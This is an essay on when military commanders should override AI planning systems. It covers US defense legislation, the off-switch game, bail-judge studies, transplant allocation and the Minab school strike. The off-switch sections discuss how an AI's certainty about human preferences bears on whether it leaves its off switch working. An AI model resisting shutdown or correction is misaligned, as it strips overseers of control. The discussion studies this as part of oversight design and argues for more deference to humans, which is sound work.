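None of the NDAA provisions had become law by mid-November 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate bill in protest at the war with Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war* (2026) reports that the vote was 50 to 46, short of the threshold needed to advance the bill.

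Three months later, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) shows that the contents were still in dispute on 12 November. Congress usually votes on a compromise version in December or January, and the negotiators could still drop or weaken the AI sections. The Pentagon's own rules may change first, because President Trump ordered it on 5 June to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons.

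## Deciding when a commander may override the plan

An override is a human decision to reject or change an AI planner's plan. The bills before Congress would give commanders the power to override, but commanders also need to know when to use it. That is harder to judge when the planner's objective includes fairness, because the officials who approved the objective have already decided how much fairness should count.

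### The case for leaving the plan alone

Suppose a planner minimises the sum of squared risks and returns Plan 3. The commander thinks a 14 percent risk is too much for company A and orders Plan 2 instead, under which everyone faces 10 percent. A defender of the planner could answer that the objective already gives company A's risk extra weight because it is high, so the commander is correcting twice for the same unfairness. The planner also compared that risk with everyone else's, searched thousands of plans, and had no personal ties to bias its choice. The commander's change saves four soldiers in company A, but four more people die in company B and five more in the village. The planner would choose Plan 2 only with an exponent above about 2.88, so the commander is giving high risks more priority than the exponent of 2 that officials approved.

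The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made a similar point about arbitrators in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator want the decision to replace their own arguments, which the arbitrator has already considered. If the loser then ignores the decision because of those same arguments, there was no point in going to arbitration.

This reasoning assumes that the objective covers the commander's complaint, but an objective uses only one definition of fairness, and the complaint may rest on another. A planner that scores companies by their average risk doesn't count the difference between an assault half facing a 24 percent risk and a reserve half facing 4 percent. It also doesn't count last week's losses unless its designers gave it a running total. A commander can check whether any term in the score would change if the complaint were unfounded. If none would,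 the score doesn't account for the complaint, and acting on it wouldn't correct for the same unfairness twice.

The defender also assumes that the planner weighs fairness better than the commander does. The planner is certainly more consistent, but people chose its weights, and it applies them to uncertain forecasts. Forecast error alone left Plans 3 and 4 practically tied under the sum of squares, so a commander who swaps one for the other goes against very little evidence.

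The claim that overriding the plan leads to more deaths holds only for a planner that minimises deaths. When the objective includes fairness, an override can save lives, as replacing Plan 3 with Plan 4 would. An override always worsens the score on the planner's own objective, but that matters only if the objective is right.

The argument therefore works against a commander who has no new information and only feels more strongly about something already included in the score, but commanders can have other reasons to override the plan.

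### Five grounds for an override

| Ground | Example | Effect of building fairness in | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander disputes the weights | Would count a villager double, when the approved weight is 1 | Largely answers it | Object to whoever set the weight |
| The commander knows a fact the model lacks | Refugees reached the village overnight | Leaves it intact | Correct the input and run the planner again |
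| The rule was not written for this case | The plan causes deaths after the operation, which the objective doesn't count | Weakens it | Override, and record why |
| The planner may not be following its rule | Another plan is safer for every group | Leaves it intact | Reject the plan and report the fault |
| The law requires a judgment on this attack | The expected civilian harm looks excessive | Leaves it intact | Cancel or suspend the attack |

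Building fairness into the planner's objectives weakens the case for an override most when the commander disputes the weights. Officials set one weight to keep plans consistent, and they lose that consistency if each commander can substitute another. This argument is weaker if nobody with proper authority approved the weight, or if it has expired. A commander who finds the approved weight abhorrent can refuse to carry out the plan, but that does not give the commander authority to impose a different weight on everyone else.

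A missing fact is different because it can change the best plan under the planner's own objective. Suppose a planner that minimises total deaths returns Plan 4, and the commander then learns that 40 refugees have moved into the village. If they face the same risks as the villagers, Plan 4 now leads to 4 + 0.16 × 140 = 26.4 expected deaths and Plan 1 to 21 + 0.01 × 140 = 22.4. Even 14 refugees would make Plan 1 better. The commander and the planner's designers agree about fairness here, so the obvious step is to enter the new figure and search again, and an override makes sense when there is no time to do so.

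Sometimes the planner has no input for a relevant fact. Suppose a planner with a cap of 5 on the village returns Plan 1, but that plan's artillery would cut the only water supply to a town outside the area, and thirty people there would die of disease over the following months. An objective that counts only deaths during the operation gives Plan 1 a total of 22 and Plan 3 a total of 25. Including the later deaths raises Plan 1's total to 52.

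Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws are too general to fit every case, so a judge should sometimes decide as the lawmaker would have done if he had been there. He called this correction equity. The designers of the planner would surely have counted the thirty deaths if they had thought of them, so by the same reasoning the commander should choose Plan 3.

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer explained the problem with such exceptions in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A restaurant may ban dogs because they usually disturb the customers. The rule keeps out some quiet dogs and lets in some noisy people. But if the waiter can ignore it whenever following it wouldn't serve its purpose, the rule has no effect, and everything depends on the waiter's judgment. Following a rule makes sense when people would make worse mistakes by judging each case for themselves.

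Letting commanders override the planner can save lives if they do so only in clear cases, but can lead to more deaths if they do so freely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner picks the wrong plan in 5 of 100 operations and each error leads to 10 deaths, or 50 in all. Commanders who may override freely catch four of these errors but also reject ten good plans, and each of those rejections leads to 5 deaths. The total rises to 10 + 50 = 60. If they override only in clear cases, catching three errors and rejecting one good plan, the total falls to 20 + 5 = 25.

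The case for deference assumes that the planner does what its designers intended, so doubt about whether it follows its rule undermines that case. Designers make mistakes, such as an equality term that improves the score when the safest group's risk rises. Raz distinguishes large mistakes from clear ones. A sum of thirty whole numbers can be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing, but a fraction in the total is clearly a mistake. Similarly, a commander can't repeat the planner's search but can see that something is wrong if another known plan has fewer deaths in every group than the one recommended. The staff can also recalculate the scores of the top few plans by hand.

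The legal ground for an override is the least affected. Besides the proportionality rule, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. No minister can remove this duty by approving a weight. However, the duty is only to stop an attack, so it doesn't allow a commander to replace a plan with one that endangers more civilians.

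### When asking the commander is worth it

A planner can carry out its plan or propose it and wait for approval. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied the same choice for a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to permit it or press the off switch. They proved that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because the human stops the robot only when the action would do harm. Waiting is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad.

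The worked case shows how much waiting can be worth. Suppose the right civilian weight w is 1 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3. For example, officials may have decided that a villager counts as one soldier if the village would benefit from the operation and as two if it wouldn't, and only the commander on the spot can find out whether it would.

| | Weighted deaths if w = 1 | Weighted deaths if w = 2 | Expected |
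|---|---|---|---|
| Always Plan 1 | 22 | 23 | 22.3 |
| Always Plan 4 | 20 | 36 | 24.8 |
| Ask a commander who knows w | 20 | 23 | 20.9 |

Plans 2 and 3 are worse than Plan 1 at both weights. A planner acting alone should therefore choose Plan 1, with 22.3 weighted deaths. A commander who knows the weight would switch to Plan 4 when w is 1, which lowers the expected figure to 20.9.

The theorem gives the same saving of 1.4. Treat the switch from Plan 1 to Plan 4 as the robot's proposed action. It saves 2 weighted deaths if w is 1 and costs 13 if w is 2. The value of waiting is the smaller of the expected gain from allowing the action when it is good and the expected loss avoided by stopping it when it is bad:

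min{0.7 × 2, 0.3 × 13} = min{1.4, 3.9} = 1.4

The planner should go ahead with Plan 1 if waiting for an answer would add more than 1.4 weighted deaths, for example because the enemy is bringing up reserves.

Real commanders make mistakes. If a commander identifies the right weight with probability q, whichever weight it is, then following them leads to

0.7 × [20q + 22(1 − q)] + 0.3 × [23q + 36(1 − q)] = 26.2 − 5.3q

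weighted deaths. This is below 22.3 only if q is greater than 3.9/5.3, or about 74 percent. A commander who is right 70 percent of the time would do more harm than good.

The kind of mistake a commander makes matters as well as the number. Wrongly choosing Plan 4 is far worse than wrongly keeping Plan 1. Suppose a commander recognises a weight of 2 in 96 percent of cases but a weight of 1 in only 62 percent. They are right only about 72 percent of the time overall, yet following their decisions lowers the expected figure to about 21.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error this way, with most mistakes occurring when little is at stake.

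An army should therefore require more evidence for some overrides than for others. A commander who wants to replace Plan 1 with Plan 4 should be at least 87 percent sure that the weight is 1, while one who wants to replace Plan 4 with Plan 1 needs to be only 13 percent sure that the weight is 2.

All this value disappears if designers give the planner one fixed weight. The average of the two possible weights is 1.3, and a planner set to 1.3 also chooses Plan 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an MDP planner can replace uncertainty about its reward with the average and behave the same way, but only if it has no chance to learn more, and asking a commander is such a chance. The planner with the fixed weight scores a switch to Plan 4 as a loss of 2.5 weighted deaths, even when the commander has correctly found that the weight is 1. By its calculations, allowing overrides gains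 nothing even if the commander is perfect, and can only do harm if the commander is fallible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

Even if a planner would never resist its commander, designers must decide whether it waits for approval and how strongly it warns against changing the plan. If they model the objective with fixed weights, they will find no benefit in waiting for approval. They should instead store the range of weights that officials consider reasonable and have the planner ask when the answer could change the plan.

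The model covers only a single decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information about the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that making a system more uncertain than the facts warrant makes it less effective, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Their example of when not to defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But they note that even a robot that knew the human's values exactly could need an off switch, since the human might know a crucial fact that the robot didn't.

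The 74 percent threshold is also hard to apply to a purely moral dispute. If the weight depends on whether the village benefits, an army can check afterwards how often a commander was right, but nobody can keep such a record for judgements about how much a villager's life ought to count. This is another reason to treat a missing fact as a better ground for an override than a disagreement over weights.

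### Judges who override risk scores

The best evidence on how well people override algorithms comes from American bail hearings. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, often with the help of a score that predicts whether the person will miss a court date or be arrested again.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in Kentucky in June 2011. Judges there already had predictions of each defendant's risk, and they began to also receive a recommendation not to require money bail when the predicted risk was low or moderate. Decisions not to require money bail in these cases rose by about 50 percent relative to high-risk cases, which came with no recommendation. Because some judges had ignored the predictions before the change, Albright separately estimated the effect of the recommendation alone, and found an increase of 30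 to 40 percent in cases near the cut-off. The likely reason is that a judge who follows a recommendation that turns out badly can share the blame with whoever designed it.

Commanders also have an incentive to approve the top-ranked plan, because they share the blame if it fails but answer alone for the result if they override it. Armies should therefore expect too few overrides when the plan is bad and everyone could later say they followed the software.

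Yet judges in Kentucky often did not follow the algorithm's recommendations. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the rate rose by only four, from 63 to 67 percent. Albright also found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. People can use an override to bring back the favouritism that the algorithm was supposed to remove.

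*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured whether judges improve decisions when they override an algorithm's recommendations to release or detain defendants. It covered 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges rejected 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall. The study compared misconduct among the defendants each judge released with the misconduct that would have occurred if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants.

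Nobody knows what detained people would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient judges released people whom stricter judges would have held. Angelova and colleagues used the results of those releases to estimate what the detained people would have done.

The overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent would have done better by overriding at random. Both groups used the information in the score in much the same way but differed in what other information they used. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became stricter with low-risk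 defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

Closer scrutiny of judges did not help much. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct changed little.

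Other workers have done better. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied staff who used a risk score to screen calls to a child-welfare hotline. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores, and the staff were less likely to follow it in those cases. They evidently had enough other information about the families to notice that something was wrong.

Only part of this applies to war. The bail study held each judge's release rate fixed, so a judge would not count as mistaken just for wanting to release more people than the designers did. It therefore measured skill at prediction and left out disputes over weights. Bail judges also have one narrow legal aim, and they usually decided from the same report that contained the score, before speaking to the defendant. A commander may have better sources of new facts, such as patrols, prisoners and a view of the ground.

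In other respects, overrides are harder to evaluate in war. An army never learns what would have happened under the rejected plan, and it doesn't assign commanders to battles at random. The judges averaged about 600 cases each, far more than the number of assaults any commander will plan, and Angelova and colleagues still couldn't reliably tell which individual judges were the good ones. An army that wants to give its best commanders more freedom would have to identify them in simulations, where it can run both plans.

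### When exceptions become routine

American transplant medicine shows what can happen when many people are allowed to depart from a ranking. For each donated organ, a computer ranks the possible recipients by urgency, distance and other factors. The local organ procurement organisation is supposed to offer the organ in that order, but it can skip patients, for instance to place a kidney before it deteriorates.

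Such exceptions rose from about 1 percent of allocations in 2019 to 18 percent in 2024, according to *AOOS Workgroup Update*, an official letter to the transplant community (Wilkerson, 2025). The federal dashboard showed 15.2 percent for June 2025, according to *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* in Becker's Hospital Review. For the 12 months to November 2025, the *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees transplants, gives a median of 15.5 percent across the 55 procurement organisations, with medians of 18.5 percent for kidneys and 4.9 percent for hearts. A median across organisations isn't a national rate, so these figures don't prove a fall since 2024. But in April 2026 the board of the national transplant network heard that early data showed a reduction since 2025, according to OPTN's meeting summary (2026).

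Transplant and discard figures give little support to the justification for skipping patients, which is that it saves organs that would otherwise go to waste. Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025) summarises research in JAMA Internal Medicine, which found that out-of-sequence kidney transplants rose from 342 in 2020 to 2,927 in 2023. The share of kidneys discarded rose by 6.8 percent over the same period, and social groups had unequal access to the kidneys given out of sequence. Discards might have risen even more without the exceptions if hospitals were recovering more hard-to-place kidneys.

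Organisations came to make exceptions much earlier. Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, reports that they used to leave the ranking at a median of place 393, after hundreds of patients had come up, but later left it at a median of place 28. They were now using a measure meant for kidneys that nobody wanted before finding out whether anybody wanted them.

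A similar drift could happen in an army. Commanders might first override a planner when it misses a fact, then when they suspect it has missed one, and eventually whenever they dislike the result. Both settings involve time pressure, and a skipped patient or a villager is unlikely to find out what happened. The comparison is weaker on motive, because skipping patients also makes the organisation's work easier, whereas overriding a planner usually makes more work for the staff.

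Armies could copy the official response. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), every procurement organisation now has a compliance report, and a working group has drafted a separate procedure for hard-to-place kidneys. OPTN says the aim is to set criteria for these kidneys in advance and keep electronic records of offers. A planner's designers could likewise write a recurring exception into the rule. Commanders would then need fewer overrides, and unusual ones would be easier to notice.

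### Why a human reviewer is often a weak safeguard

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and shifts the blame to the person overseeing it. Green recommended that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, then provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

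Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends or to overlook what it fails to mention. In a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) found that people with a very reliable but imperfect aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than people with no aid did. Automation bias has also led to deaths from friendly fire. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, after the system classified the aircraft as missiles.

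People can also lose the skill they need to override a plan well. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent before they began using it. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the fall, but its size is worrying. A commander who has approved many automated plans may similarly have little practice at dividing danger between companies.

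An army can gather the evidence Green demands by testing its reviewers. In exercises, it could show commanders a mixture of sound plans and plans with planted faults, such as an outdated headcount for the village, then count how many faults they catch and how many sound plans they reject. The calculation about the civilian weight requires those two figures. Commanders could also plan some exercises without software, to maintain their planning skills and check whether they are losing them.

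### What is known about the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a United Nations mission that reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

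The main cause of the Minab school strike seems to have been outdated intelligence. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the military's intelligence on it. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) also treats the strike as an intelligence failure. Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, blamed outdated imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that the software was at fault.

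Much less is known about the human review. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led American forces in the region but is outside the inquiry, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The public therefore doesn't know who reviewed the target, how long they had, or whether they saw the date of the imagery.

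Including fairness in the objective would probably not have prevented the strike. If the record listed the school as a military building, a planner would have forecast no children there, so no weight or cap would have stopped the strike, as with the 2017 bombing in Mosul. Only someone who knew about the school could have stopped it, and a reviewer who checked the target against the same record would have found nothing wrong. Human review adds protection against this kind of error only if the reviewer has a separate source of information.

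US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The AI could help if it compares each record with recent images, because it can check thousands of sites that analysts have no time for. It would help much less if it only checked old records against one another. Past experience gives no reason to assume success. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia had reduced civilian harm.

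A planner could make the missing information harder to overlook. For each building near a target, it could display the date and source of the latest evidence about who is inside, and withhold any casualty forecast based on evidence older than a set limit. The commander would then have to order a new check of the building or sign a statement that no new check had been made.
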